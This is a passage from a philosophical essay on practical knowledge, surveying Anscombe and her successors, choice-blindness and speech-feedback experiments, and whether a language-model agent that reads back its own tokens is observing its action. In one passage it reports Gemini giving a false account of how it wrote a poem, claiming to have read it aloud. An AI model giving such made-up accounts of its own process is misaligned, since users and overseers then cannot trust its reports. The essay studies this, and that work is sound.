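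Setiya's account, on which the belief guides and motivates what the agent does, handles the chasm case better, because know-how entitles the agent to the belief. Unlike the walker, who knows how to walk, the leaper has only the promise that confidence will work. Know-how also explains why agents deserve credit when their beliefs about their actions turn out true, and why this is no accident.

The hardest case for Setiya is his own example of a patient recovering from paralysis, who tries to clench a fist behind their back while the hand is under anaesthetic. The patient isn't sure they can do it and can't feel or see whether they are doing it, but the fist closes. They seem to have clenched it intentionally without believing that they were doing so. Setiya replies that belief comes in degrees and that, in forming the intention, the patient becomes more confident than they would otherwise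 be. This preserves a connection between intention and belief, but Setiya has to admit that people sometimes do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them. The example makes this hard to deny, although Anscombe would not have accepted it.

Paul avoids Grice's worry by putting the intention first and the inferred belief about the action second. Because the intention, not the belief, causes the action, the agent's knowledge of the action is speculative in Anscombe's sense, even though the agent never has to look. A natural objection is that this knowledge contributes nothing to the action. Paul can answer that it doesn't need to, because the intention already guides what the agent does. The inferred belief can still be useful, since a shopper who concludes that the packet isn't butter can put it back.

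Paul also argues against Anscombe's side that if practical knowledge is a way of representing what one is doing, it should include the side effects one knows about, and then it will be hard to keep them out of what one intends. For example, the man at the pump notices that his moving arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery, and he knows that he is casting it just as he knows that he is pumping. Schwenkler replies that the two pieces of knowledge may play different parts in what the man does. He will see to the pump if the water stops, but he may do no more than regret it if the shadow disappears.

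Campbell proposes a larger change in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, arguing that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that other knowledge involves belief. Suppose she knows that she is drinking her coffee and that she is also sloshing it out of the cup. If both pieces of knowledge are beliefs, we have to explain why only the first is practical. If knowing that she is drinking it involves her intention to drink it, that intention already accounts for the difference.

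Most philosophers would object that nobody can know something without believing it. Campbell answers with John Hyman's account of knowledge, on which knowing a fact is being able to use it as one's reason for doing, believing, wanting or doubting something. A person who knows that the pangolin is endangered can be sad for that reason, and a belief gives them this ability. A person who is going to the bar can check their wallet for that reason, but here an intention gives them the ability.

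Campbell supports the proposal with an example of failure in which she is on her way to the bar to meet a friend, but runs into her housemate, gets talking, and absent-mindedly walks home with her. When the friend calls, she will say that she meant to go. It would be absurd to say that she had believed she was going and that all the evidence had supported this. Campbell argues that a failed attempt at ordinary knowledge leaves a belief, whereas this one leaves an intention.

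### A bell with a cut wire

A visitor presses the button beside a front door. A friend in the car asks what the visitor is doing, and the visitor answers, "I'm ringing the bell." But someone has cut the wire inside the wall, so the bell doesn't ring.

The visitor is certainly trying to ring the bell, but is not ringing it. Anscombe's nearest case is the man at the pump who says he is replenishing the house's water supply, unaware that there is a hole in the pipe. She says that a condition for his statement's truth is not met. By that standard the visitor's statement is also false, so it can't express knowledge.

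In §45, Anscombe seems to contradict this. She imagines writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard and says that if the chalk left no mark, her knowledge "would have been the same". Chen (2021) defends the remark in *The Content of Practical Knowledge*. A man who happens to click out the beat of a song as he pumps doesn't *fail* when the rhythm goes wrong, because he was never intentionally clicking it out. The visitor, by contrast, has failed to ring the bell, so "ringing the bell" must still be one of the descriptions under which they understand what they are doing. Chen concludes that the visitor keeps their practical knowledge and lacks only the theoretical knowledge that would be expressed in the same words.

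For the visitor to have failed, there must still be something they failed at, but an intention would be enough. Newstead describes a teacher who plans what to write on the board and doesn't manage to write it. The teacher was right about what they were going to write, in the sense of what they had planned, but wrong to claim to know that they were going to write it.

Hubbs discusses another of Anscombe's comparisons, in which an army doctor orders a soldier to clench his teeth, and the soldier takes them out and hands them over. "Don't clench your teeth" would contradict the order, but the fact that the teeth are false does not. In the same way, Anscombe thinks, a person contradicts the man at the pump by saying "Oh, no, you aren't" and attacking the pipe with a pickaxe. A householder would likewise contradict the visitor by going to cut the bell wire. This helps explain what it is to oppose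 someone's purpose. But a visitor who learns about the wire will rightly withdraw the statement, because "I'm ringing the bell", unlike an order, also answers the question of whether anyone is ringing it.

It is also hard to find a mistake in the visitor's performance. They pressed the right button properly, unlike someone who says "Now I press Button A" but presses Button B. The visitor still responds to the news differently from the detective, by knocking rather than changing a record.

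On the formal reading, much is left, because the visitor is still pressing the button in order to ring the bell, and that is the true answer if someone asks why. On the efficient reading, the intention moved the finger, but its effects stopped at the cut. Velleman would have to say that the visitor's expectation didn't make itself true. Setiya can say that the visitor knows how to ring a doorbell and was entitled to a belief that happened to be false. On Paul's account, the visitor drew a reasonable inference from the intention and the assumption that the bell worked.

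The case is a little awkward for Campbell. The visitor still intends to ring the bell, as Campbell would predict, but it would also be natural for them to say "Oh, I thought I was ringing it." Campbell has an answer, since she reads Anscombe as holding that a successful agent normally has both speculative and practical knowledge of the action, and the leftover belief could come from the speculative kind. This answer is consistent, but it makes what people say after a failure weaker evidence for her view than the example of the walk home suggested.

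A true prediction is not enough, as a change to the story shows. Suppose a child inside sees the visitor at the door and sets off the bell by hand. The bell rings just when the visitor expected, but the visitor didn't ring it.

### Conditions for practical knowledge

All these accounts share one requirement, unless one follows Chen in letting practical knowledge survive failure:

1. The agent is in fact doing the thing, under the description by which they know it.

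Anscombe, on the formal reading, adds:

2. The agent's understanding gives the action its order of means and ends, so that without it the same movements would not be that intentional action.
3. If what the agent does differs from what they take themselves to be doing, and nothing else is wrong, the mistake is in the performance.
4. The knowledge does not rest on observation. (Schwenkler drops this condition.)

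The efficient reading requires the following, which Schwenkler combines with the formal conditions:

5. The action is within the agent's power, and the state helps to produce it and keep it on course, so that a change in the state would change what the agent does.

For Velleman:

6. The state is an expectation of doing the thing, which arises from a desire for its own fulfilment and which the agent understands in that way.
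7. The expectation makes itself true by moving the agent to act.

For Setiya:

8. The state involves a belief about what the agent is doing, and this belief guides and motivates the action.
9. The agent knows how to do the thing, and this is why the belief comes out true.

For Paul, whose conditions are for knowing one's own action and do not make the knowledge practical in Anscombe's sense:

10. The agent has an intention that is producing the action.
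11. The agent infers what they are doing from that intention and from what they know of their abilities and circumstances.

For Campbell:

12. The agent intends to do the thing and is carrying out that intention.
13. Because of the intention, the agent can use the fact that they are doing it as a reason for doing or thinking something else.

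## What people accept as their own words and choices

Psychologists have studied what people do when they see or hear a result that seems normal but isn't what they did. In several well-known experiments, many people said nothing, and some went on to explain or apologise for things they hadn't done. If people know their own actions without observation, one might expect them to notice the difference.

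### Reasons for choosing stockings and faces

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked why. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that people were shopping around and held off choosing until they had seen the later pairs.

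They concluded that people explain their choices using common assumptions about why anyone chooses things. Another of their studies supports this rather better than the stocking study does. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no measurable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted much the same effect. It would be odd for them to make the same mistake if the students who read the passage had been consulting their own minds.

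The stocking experiment is harder to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper may have picked the last pair because the knit seemed finer, and it may have seemed finer because it came last. In that case the shopper gave the right reason and was unaware only of its cause. But the experiment can't show whether shoppers had this reason when they chose or thought of it when the interviewer asked.

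Psychologists call a sincere explanation that has no basis in what happened "confabulation". *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect it. An experimenter showed each participant photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then turned the photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to give the participant the photograph they had rejected.

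The 120 participants reported only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including what they said in an interview afterwards, they detected at most 26%. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% at the time. Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had picked, such as her smile when the face they were shown was solemn. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces that had not been swapped.

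Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Researchers have since found it with jam, tea, voices and political opinions. In 2026, others adapted the method to people who compare AI answers and to language models.

Forgetting doesn't seem to fully explain why people accept altered ratings as their own. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate the likeability of faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them three of their ratings shifted by three points. Participants noticed about 40% of these changes. When they later learned that some ratings were false and tried to recall the originals, they gave the false rating in only about 3% of cases. They recalled the original about as well whether or not they had noticed the change, although some may have rated the face again instead of remembering.

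### Saying one word and hearing another

Participants explaining why they chose a photograph have already made the choice, but *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that interfered with an action as people performed it. Seventy-eight Swedish speakers took a Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the colour the word names. They heard their own voices through sound-isolating headsets. From a hidden control room, the experimenters recorded each person saying *grå* (grey) and *grön* (green). Later, when the person said one of these words, software blocked the sound and played the recording of the other, so someone who said "green" heard themselves say "grey". The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

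When the recording started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, people detected 32% of the exchanges, and they were certain in no more than 4% of cases. When the timing was worse, they detected 55.5%. The experimenters counted even a vague suspicion as a detection, and they dropped every trial after a person's first detection because that person then knew to listen for exchanges.

On the trials where people noticed nothing, they answered with the word they had heard 38.5% of the time. In another 16.5%, they corrected themselves, for example by saying "no, green" before the question had appeared. In 29.7%, they answered with the word they had actually said, but said in the interview that they thought they had made a mistake. Lind and colleagues add these together and conclude that people took the inserted word for their own in 85% of the undetected exchanges. After ordinary trials,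 people correctly reported what they had said 99.4% of the time.

Meekings, Boebinger and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Know What We're Saying?*, point out that people hear their own voices mainly through the bones of the head. The headset replaced only the sound that reached the ear through the air, so speakers still had some evidence of the real word from bone conduction and their mouth movements. Lind and colleagues accept this, and infer that what people hear through the air can override this other evidence when they work out what they have said.

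The psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump had reported a similar effect in typing in 2010. Skilled typists copied single words while the computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and put errors into words they had typed correctly. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) says that the typists took credit for the corrected words and accepted blame for the inserted errors. Yet their typing slowed down after a real error, even if the computer had corrected it, but not after an error that the computer had inserted.

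Logan and Crump concluded that typists monitor their typing in two ways. An inner loop checks the keystrokes, and an outer loop checks whether the right word has appeared. According to ScienceBlog, Logan still considered intention and action tightly coupled in skilled typing, and said that "conscious control is not an illusion".

### Matching a prediction or judging a cause

Psychologists disagree about what gives people the sense that they have done something. On a comparator account, the brain uses its command to the muscles to predict how the movement will feel, look or sound, then compares this prediction with the feedback. If the two match, the person experiences the action as their own. A mismatch indicates that something has gone wrong or that someone else was responsible. This account has some support from neuroscience, since the auditory cortex responds less strongly when people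 speak than when they listen to a recording of the same words.

On an inferential account, people judge what they did from whatever evidence they have, usually without being aware of it. The speaker in the headset hears their own voice give a possible answer in the test just as they speak. They are the most likely source of the word, so they take it to be theirs.

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) argue in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* that comparator models of speech assume a speaker forms a clear intention before speaking and then checks the feedback against it. If so, speakers who meant to say "green" but heard "grey" should have noticed the error, but on most well-timed trials they didn't. This is stronger evidence against a comparator that works on meaning than against one that works on movements or sounds, because *grå* (grey) and *grön* (green) are pronounced similarly.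 Comparator models can also explain why speakers detected the substitution when it was badly timed, since a late word fails to match the prediction. The view that speakers use feedback to work out what they said can explain this too, since a late word is less likely to be one's own.

In the original report, *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind and colleagues also raise the possibility that speakers often have no detailed preview of what they are going to say. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had similarly proposed that many candidate phrasings compete until one wins, so speakers learn exactly what they are saying as they say it. This may well be true of conversation, but the Stroop test is poor evidence for it, because participants made errors on only about 2% of ordinary trials and so nearly always had a definite word to say.

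Vogel and colleagues separated the movement people make when choosing from its result. Eighty people looked at pairs of faces, which then disappeared behind pictures of playing cards, and dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. Participants accepted the wrong face 77% of the time when the computer swapped the faces, but only 27% of the time when it forced the cursor towards the wrong face instead. When it did both, the cursor moved towards the wrong card but the face they wanted appeared, and they rejected it on 59% of trials.

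A comparator that checked the result against the original preference should have found nothing wrong. Participants may have followed the rule of thumb that if the cursor went to the wrong place, the face there couldn't be the one they chose. Vogel and colleagues consider this plausible but couldn't establish it from their data. The typing results also suggest that people need not rely on a single method. Something like a comparator could regulate the fingers while typists judge from the screen whether they typed the word correctly.

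### Noticing without saying so

All the face experiments above measured what people said. A participant who notices a swap may keep quiet out of politeness, because they blame themselves, or because they think it is part of the test. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) call this covert detection, and in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* they tried to find out how often it happens.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of photographs on a computer. On eight of thirty trials, the computer then showed them the picture they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They looked at it for five seconds before explaining their choice, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards the experimenters told them about the swaps and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet.

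Participants had reported 56% of the swaps at the time. They now identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, and wrongly marked only about 3% of the unchanged pairs. Ten people had reported no swaps during the experiment, but they identified the swapped pairs as well as everyone else did. Nine of them said they had assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many of those who had reported only some swaps had at first thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant said "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing it.

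Pupil measurements support what people said afterwards. People's pupils widened more on swapped trials than on normal ones, whether or not they reported the swap. The researchers could use the size of this response to tell swapped trials from normal ones 65.5% of the time, but they couldn't use it to tell reported swaps from unreported ones. They acknowledge that some of these comparisons had few trials, so they could have missed a small difference.

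The evidence is weaker for swaps that people never identified, even on the sheet. The first experiment had only 16 usable trials of this kind, and the pupil widening was not statistically significant. It was significant in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, but these participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may have noticed the others and forgotten which faces were swapped, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Or their pupils may have responded to a mismatch they were never aware of. An earlier study of pupils in choice blindness favoured this kind of explanation. Grassi and colleagues argue against it, but their best evidence is the memory test, which worked much better for the colour photographs than for the faces.

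An older replication is consistent with Grassi and colleagues' results. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that 32 participants in Singapore reported only 17% of face swaps at the time. The researchers then told participants that only one of two groups had seen swapped faces, although everyone had. 81% said they were in the group that had seen them. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these answers may have been guesses.

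Given these results, the 13% in the original study cannot be used as an estimate of how many swaps people noticed. A participant who knows that they chose the other photograph, but explains choosing the one in front of them to be cooperative, has not lost track of their choice. They are also not confabulating, because they know that they made the explanation up.

Some choice blindness is probably real. Grassi and colleagues think covert detection also happens in the card-trick version, but they admit their results may not fully apply to it. Someone who has just watched an experimenter slide a card across the table has much more reason to distrust their own memory than someone looking at a computer. The effect also seems to depend a good deal on whether people can tell the options apart and care about them. When children chose between familiar brands of chocolate, they noticed about 85% of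 the swaps.

Grassi and colleagues did not test speech or typing. Some of the people in headsets may have suspected a trick and repeated the word they heard because they thought the experimenters wanted that answer. Suspicion doesn't explain as easily why others said "no, green" before being asked anything, since someone who knew they had just said "green" would have had nothing to correct. In the typing study, the typists' fingers did not slow after the inserted errors, so they showed no sign of the surprise seen in the pupils. However, a typist could suspect the computer and keep typing at the same speed, so this doesn't settle whether they were deceived.

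### The case against Anscombe

A sceptic can use Anscombe's own notion of observation against her. The headset experiment was close to an ideal test of whether people rely on a sign, since the speaker said "green" and only the sound was different. If speakers knew what they were saying without observation, the sound should not have affected what they took themselves to have said, but in most of the undetected exchanges it did. The sceptic infers that people learn what they have said by hearing it, and that they don't notice this in daily life because they hear the same words they said.

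The typists seem to confirm this, because they gave up a true belief about what they had typed when the screen contradicted it. The sceptic can extend the argument to reasons. If people can explain a choice they never made as fluently as one they did make, their ordinary explanations may also be guesses based on what is in front of them. On this view, practical knowledge is an illusion that survives because things usually turn out as people intend.

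The extension to reasons is the weakest part of the argument, even leaving aside covert detection. Anscombe's claim is about what people are doing, whereas the participants were explaining something they had done. The swaps didn't make anyone wrong about which photograph they were pointing at while they pointed. The participants' reasons also differ from those of Anscombe's man at the pump, because someone who prefers a face for its smile isn't using the smile to achieve anything. If the participants had a further purpose in pointing, it was to answer the experimenter, and they knew that.

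Most of the typing evidence doesn't count against Anscombe either. She claimed that people know their intentional actions without observation, and typists don't make errors intentionally. When the computer corrected an error, the typist's mistaken claim to have typed the word correctly could have come from their intention to do so or from what they saw on the screen. The screen conflicted with what the typist had intentionally done only when the computer inserted an error. The accurate record kept by the fingers doesn't support Anscombe, because the typists couldn't report it and she was concerned with what agents can say.

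Exchanged speech is a more serious problem for Anscombe's view. People said the word they meant to say, and a moment later many of them believed they had said another. An Anscombean can answer that evidence may overrule what someone knows even if their knowledge was not based on it. Suppose a doctor shows a patient a convincing live video in which the patient's bent leg appears straight. The patient may well conclude that the leg is straight, but it doesn't follow that they ordinarily learn the position of their legs by watching a screen. To show that speakers depend on hearing, an experiment would have to remove the sound rather than falsify it. Lind and colleagues mention that people who go deaf after learning to speak can remain intelligible for a long time, and presumably they also know what they are saying. A sceptic may reply that they know this by feeling their mouths move, but few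 people could describe those feelings well enough to use them as signs of one word rather than another.

The self-corrections also support Anscombe's account. In nearly half of the undetected exchanges, people treated "grey" as a slip of the tongue rather than concluding that they must have been trying to say it. They still took themselves to be naming the colour of the print and thought the mistake was in the performance, as Anscombe says of the person who announces Button A and presses Button B. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because they could have worked out the right answer from their memory of the screen.

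Even on this reply, if speakers defer to a recording so quickly, they have less authority over what they have just said than Anscombe's examples suggest. The postcard writer can say with his eyes shut what he has written. But if he opened them and saw a different sentence in what looked like his own handwriting, he might well believe he had written it. It would be much harder to convince him that he hadn't been writing to his sister about the weather.

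An older experiment, which Vogel and colleagues also describe, misled people during the action itself. In 1998 Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to move a stylus to a target while watching only a trace of the movement on a screen. The computer bent the trace, so people had to move the hidden hand off course to keep it straight. As long as the trace reached the target, they didn't realise they were doing this. The result counts against the view that people always know how their limbs are moving. Anscombe had allowed for such cases with the physiologist's device for keeping an object level. The participants knew that they were moving the stylus to the target, and were mistaken only about a movement they hadn't set out to make.

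A more direct test would stop people partway through an action and ask what they were doing. Nisbett and Wilson said that their studies could not show that people would be wrong if interrupted during the process. In the speech experiment, the question came after the word was over. One could instead cut speakers off mid-sentence and ask what they were saying, before they had heard the rest. If Dennett is right, they would often know roughly what they meant but not the words they were about to use. That would be a problem for theories in which a finished message comes before speech, but much less of a problem for Anscombe, who didn't think an action needs a complete inner plan before it begins.

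## Whether a model reading back its own output is observing it

When the agent that renamed dateutils.py answers a question about what it is doing, its context window contains instructions, replies from its tools, and tokens it wrote itself. The network takes in all this text in the same way. But whether the agent is observing its action depends on whether it relies on the text as separate evidence of the action and would simply correct its claim if the text contradicted it.

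### Instructions, tool results and the model's own words

Tool results are the clearest case of observation. When a command to rename a file finishes, the harness adds the exit code 0 to the prompt, and the agent reports that it has renamed the file. Anyone can describe the 0 without mentioning a file, so it is a separate sign of the renaming. Engineers can also easily change the sign without changing the fact, because they can replay an agent's run with recorded or imitation tool outputs, as Hydari and Iqbal point out. If an engineer left the renamed file alone but returned an error message, the agent would very likely say that the command had failed.

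If the command had failed, the agent would probably correct its claim and try again, like the man with the gauge, who attends to his pump when the needle stops. Its knowledge may therefore be practical in Schwenkler's sense, even though it still depends on a sign.

An instruction, such as the request to fix the failing test, is normally more like the list that the shopper's wife gives him, because changing it usually changes what the agent does. But an agent can also use an instruction as evidence of what it is doing, as a detective might use a stolen copy of the shopping list. Suppose that after two hundred commands the agent says it is fixing the test, and its only basis for saying so is that the request is still at the top of its context. If someone had edited the request in the meantime, the agent would misdescribe the commands it had already run.

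A language model agent that has written "I will rename the file" can carry out that plan, or it can read the sentence to find out what it has been doing. It is also unclear whether the agent can tell that it wrote the sentence, except by finding it in its own part of the conversation.

### The replay argument

The replay argument concludes that the network keeps no record of who wrote the text. It applies to a standard transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and goes as follows:

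1. With fixed weights, the activations and cached states at each position depend only on the tokens up to and including that position.
2. The random number that selects a token goes into the sampling software. The network receives only the selected token.
3. So if one copy of a model writes a text and another copy receives the same text in the same place, both are in the same state at the end of it.
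4. What a copy says next depends only on that state and on new random numbers. If someone asks the two copies whether they wrote the text, they are equally likely to say yes.
5. Only one of them wrote it, so the state cannot by itself record authorship.

The first premise follows from how a transformer works. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states it as a lemma, and *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) gives a step-by-step version, in which the next internal state depends only on the current one and the incoming token. A business proposal in Zhang's *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) relies on the same premise. Zhang suggests that publishers compute the cached states for a document once and sell access to other people's agents, so those agents need not process the document themselves. In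 a small test, a model that loaded a stored cache produced the same 24 tokens as when it processed the text from scratch. The test compared two ways of reading, but the same reasoning applies when comparing writing with reading.

The premise about sampling is also hard to dispute. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats the network's probabilities as depending only on the earlier tokens, not on the random numbers used to select them.

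The markers in the context that show which turns are the model's are a kind of testimony about who wrote the text. They are tokens too, and a developer can put any text between them. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* explains that earlier turns in Claude's name need not have come from Claude. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) notes that any language model given another model's conversation history would act as if it had been in that conversation.

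The argument does not show that the two copies have the same knowledge. Suppose someone remembers a trip to Lisbon, and a surgeon gives a second person an identical brain state. Only the first person remembers going to Lisbon, although neither could tell which of the two they were. Similarly, a philosopher who thinks knowledge depends partly on its history could say that only the copy that wrote the text knows that it did. But that copy still could not tell its case from the other's.

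### A three-token example

Suppose the agent is about to write a three-word instruction to one of its tools. The network gives "rename" a probability of 60%, "copy" 30% and "delete" 10%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and picks "rename" if the number is below 0.6, "copy" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "delete" if it is higher. It draws 0.72, so the agent writes "copy". The network then gives "the" 90% and "file" 80%, and the software picks both, so the agent has written "copy the file".

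In another run, a developer types "copy the file" into the agent's turn. Just before "copy", the network computes the same probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, because it has not yet received any of the developer's words. It then computes the same keys and values for "copy", "the" and "file" as in the earlier run. The number 0.72 appears nowhere in the network in either run.

The agent may still be able to compare the text with what it would have written. Later positions can attend to the position before "copy", where the network computed how likely that word was. Suppose half of such instructions come from the agent and half from a developer. The developer starts with "delete" half the time and with "rename" or "copy" a quarter of the time each, then always continues as the agent does. If an instruction starts with "rename", the odds that the agent wrote it are the agent's 0.6 to the developer's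 0.25, or 2.4 to 1. If it starts with "delete", they are 0.1 to 0.5, or 1 to 5.

An agent that judged by these odds would be right 70% of the time. But it would disown every "delete" it had written, which is a tenth of its own instructions, and claim half of the developer's as its own. It would be like someone who finds an unsigned note in a drawer and infers from its style, quite possibly correctly, that they wrote it.

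### Rounding errors, deleted reasoning and altered activations

The replay argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. That order can differ between writing and reading, because software usually generates a reply one token at a time but processes a prompt all at once. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) tested the effect on a model with 14 billion parameters, using 200 difficult science questions. The model wrote part of its reasoning, then continued either from the cache it had built while writing or from a cache rebuilt by reading the same tokens all at once. With 16-bit numbers, the continuations differed on 166 of the 200 questions, though the overall score barely changed. With more precise 32-bit numbers and identical starting texts, none differed. *The Illusion of Equivalence*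 (2026) also reports that 16-bit models produce different output with and without the cache.

So a model that wrote a text and one that read it can be in slightly different states, but the difference is not a record of authorship. Lorup also rebuilt 12 caches by feeding the model the same tokens one at a time, and each exactly matched the cache from writing. The rounding errors therefore come from how the software processed the text.

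Deleted reasoning is a more interesting exception. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary of each block, and then delete the block. The model computes the cached states for a summary while it can still attend to the full reasoning. When the researchers kept the summaries but recomputed these states without the reasoning, accuracy on thirty competition mathematics problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. They also hid a random five-digit number in a block of reasoning and trained a small network to recover it from the summary's cached states. The network recovered 60–70% of the digits, compared with 10% for guessing, although the summary had nothing to do with the number.

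This model's state depends on tokens deleted from its context as well as those that remain. The replay argument needs only a small amendment, because a second copy that received the same reasoning and then lost it would be in the same state. The researchers had put the five-digit number in the reasoning themselves, and the states still carried it.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, some older Claude models drop their earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message, and process the conversation as though that reasoning had never been there. Newer models keep it. Anthropic also attaches an encrypted signature to each block of reasoning so that its software can check that Claude generated the block. On recent models, the software also checks whether anyone has changed the earlier conversation, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*.

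This is a real record of authorship, but the software, not the network, checks it. A model that had learned about these checks in training could at most infer that the reasoning in its context was genuine. Even then, the reasoning might have come from another Claude model, because some Claude models can use each other's reasoning.

The argument also assumes that nobody interferes with the activations. Experimenters can add a pattern to them directly, and if the software keeps the cache, some effect may remain that nobody could reproduce from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines whether models recognise such interference. It adds trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something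 unusual rather than the interference itself. Even a model that reliably detected tampering would not thereby know which words it had written in ordinary use.

### A model that estimates its own temperature

Comșa and Shanahan describe a case in which a model learns its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, by reading its own text. After the network produces its scores, the sampling software divides each one by the temperature and then turns them into probabilities, so the network never receives the setting. In the earlier example of a customer-service agent, the most likely action had a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1. This rises to 87% at 0.5 and falls to 52% at 1.5.

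Comșa and Shanahan first asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature. It usually denied having one, and sometimes thought the question was about body heat. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and to judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and concluded that its temperature was low because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents", and concluded that its temperature was high.

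Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report of its own temperature, inferred from a sentence it wrote, as a minimal kind of introspection, because the temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the report. They contrast this with a case in which Gemini was asked to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan take this account to be an imitation of what human writers say.

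Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a causal connection is not enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. They can tell whether they have a fever, but nobody would call this introspection. To introspect, they argue, a system must learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

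They asked four newer models for factual, neutral or crazy sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models that were given the request and the sentence. Neither group did better than chance.

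The first of these experiments comes close to an ideal test of observation, because the researchers changed the style of the sentence but not the temperature, and the reports followed the style. The style is also separate from the temperature, since one can describe it without mentioning any setting. If a model learned that its estimate was wrong, it would only have to correct the estimate. When a model estimates its temperature correctly in this way, it knows something about itself by observation.

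A model could in principle do better than an outside reader, because a high temperature makes the software pick unlikely tokens more often, and the network has computed how likely each token was. But the models in this experiment showed no such advantage. It would also be a mistake to generalise from temperature to action, because the software applies temperature after the network has finished. Temperature is therefore more like a person's blood pressure, which people usually need an instrument to find out, than like something the person is doing.

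### Objections to calling it observation

One objection is that attention uses internal states rather than reading words as a person reads a page. *KV-PRM* (2026) argues that these states carry more information than the text. Many different states can lead the network to write the same token, so the token doesn't reveal which state the network was in. This is true of a single token. In the three-token example, nobody could tell from the word "copy" that the network had preferred "rename".

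The model and all the tokens so far together determine the model's internal state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer different texts almost surely lead to different states, and describes a method for recovering the exact text from the states. The states therefore contain only what can be computed from the text and the model. A person who reads the transcript doesn't have the results of that computation, so a model may well be better placed than a human reader to interpret its own text, but a copy of the model that never wrote the text would be just as well placed.

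Anscombe's distinction does not depend on sense organs, so a model could be observing its tokens even though no sense organ comes between it and them. If someone relies on a tingle to tell that their knee is bent, Anscombe would call this observation, even though they don't look at or touch the knee. A model also takes in the user's words without a sense organ, and nobody infers that it knows what the user wants without reading them. Its own words go out to the sampling software and come back in the same way that the user's words arrive. One could still object that the words never leave the agent because this whole loop belongs to it, but that depends on whether the context window is part of the agent.

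The comparison with human speech is harder to answer. A person halfway through a sentence also depends on what they have just said, and in the headset experiment many people believed they had said a word they had only heard. So if a model that reads back its own output is observing it, perhaps people observe their own speech too.

People don't depend entirely on hearing to know what they have said, since those who have gone deaf presumably still know. But if the software removes a model's earlier tokens and their cached states, the model has nothing left from which to tell what it wrote, and could at best guess what it would have written.

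People also use their earlier words for more than one purpose. A speaker who keeps track of the start of a sentence so that the end will agree with it is like O'Shaughnessy's conductor, who listens to the orchestra to shape what comes next. A model mostly uses its earlier tokens in this way, to produce the next one. This hardly counts as observing, because the model is not yet making any claim about itself. So the objection succeeds against the view that a model observes its output whenever it processes it, but it doesn't apply when a model consults its earlier tokens to say what it has done.

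### Past output, action in progress and effects in the world

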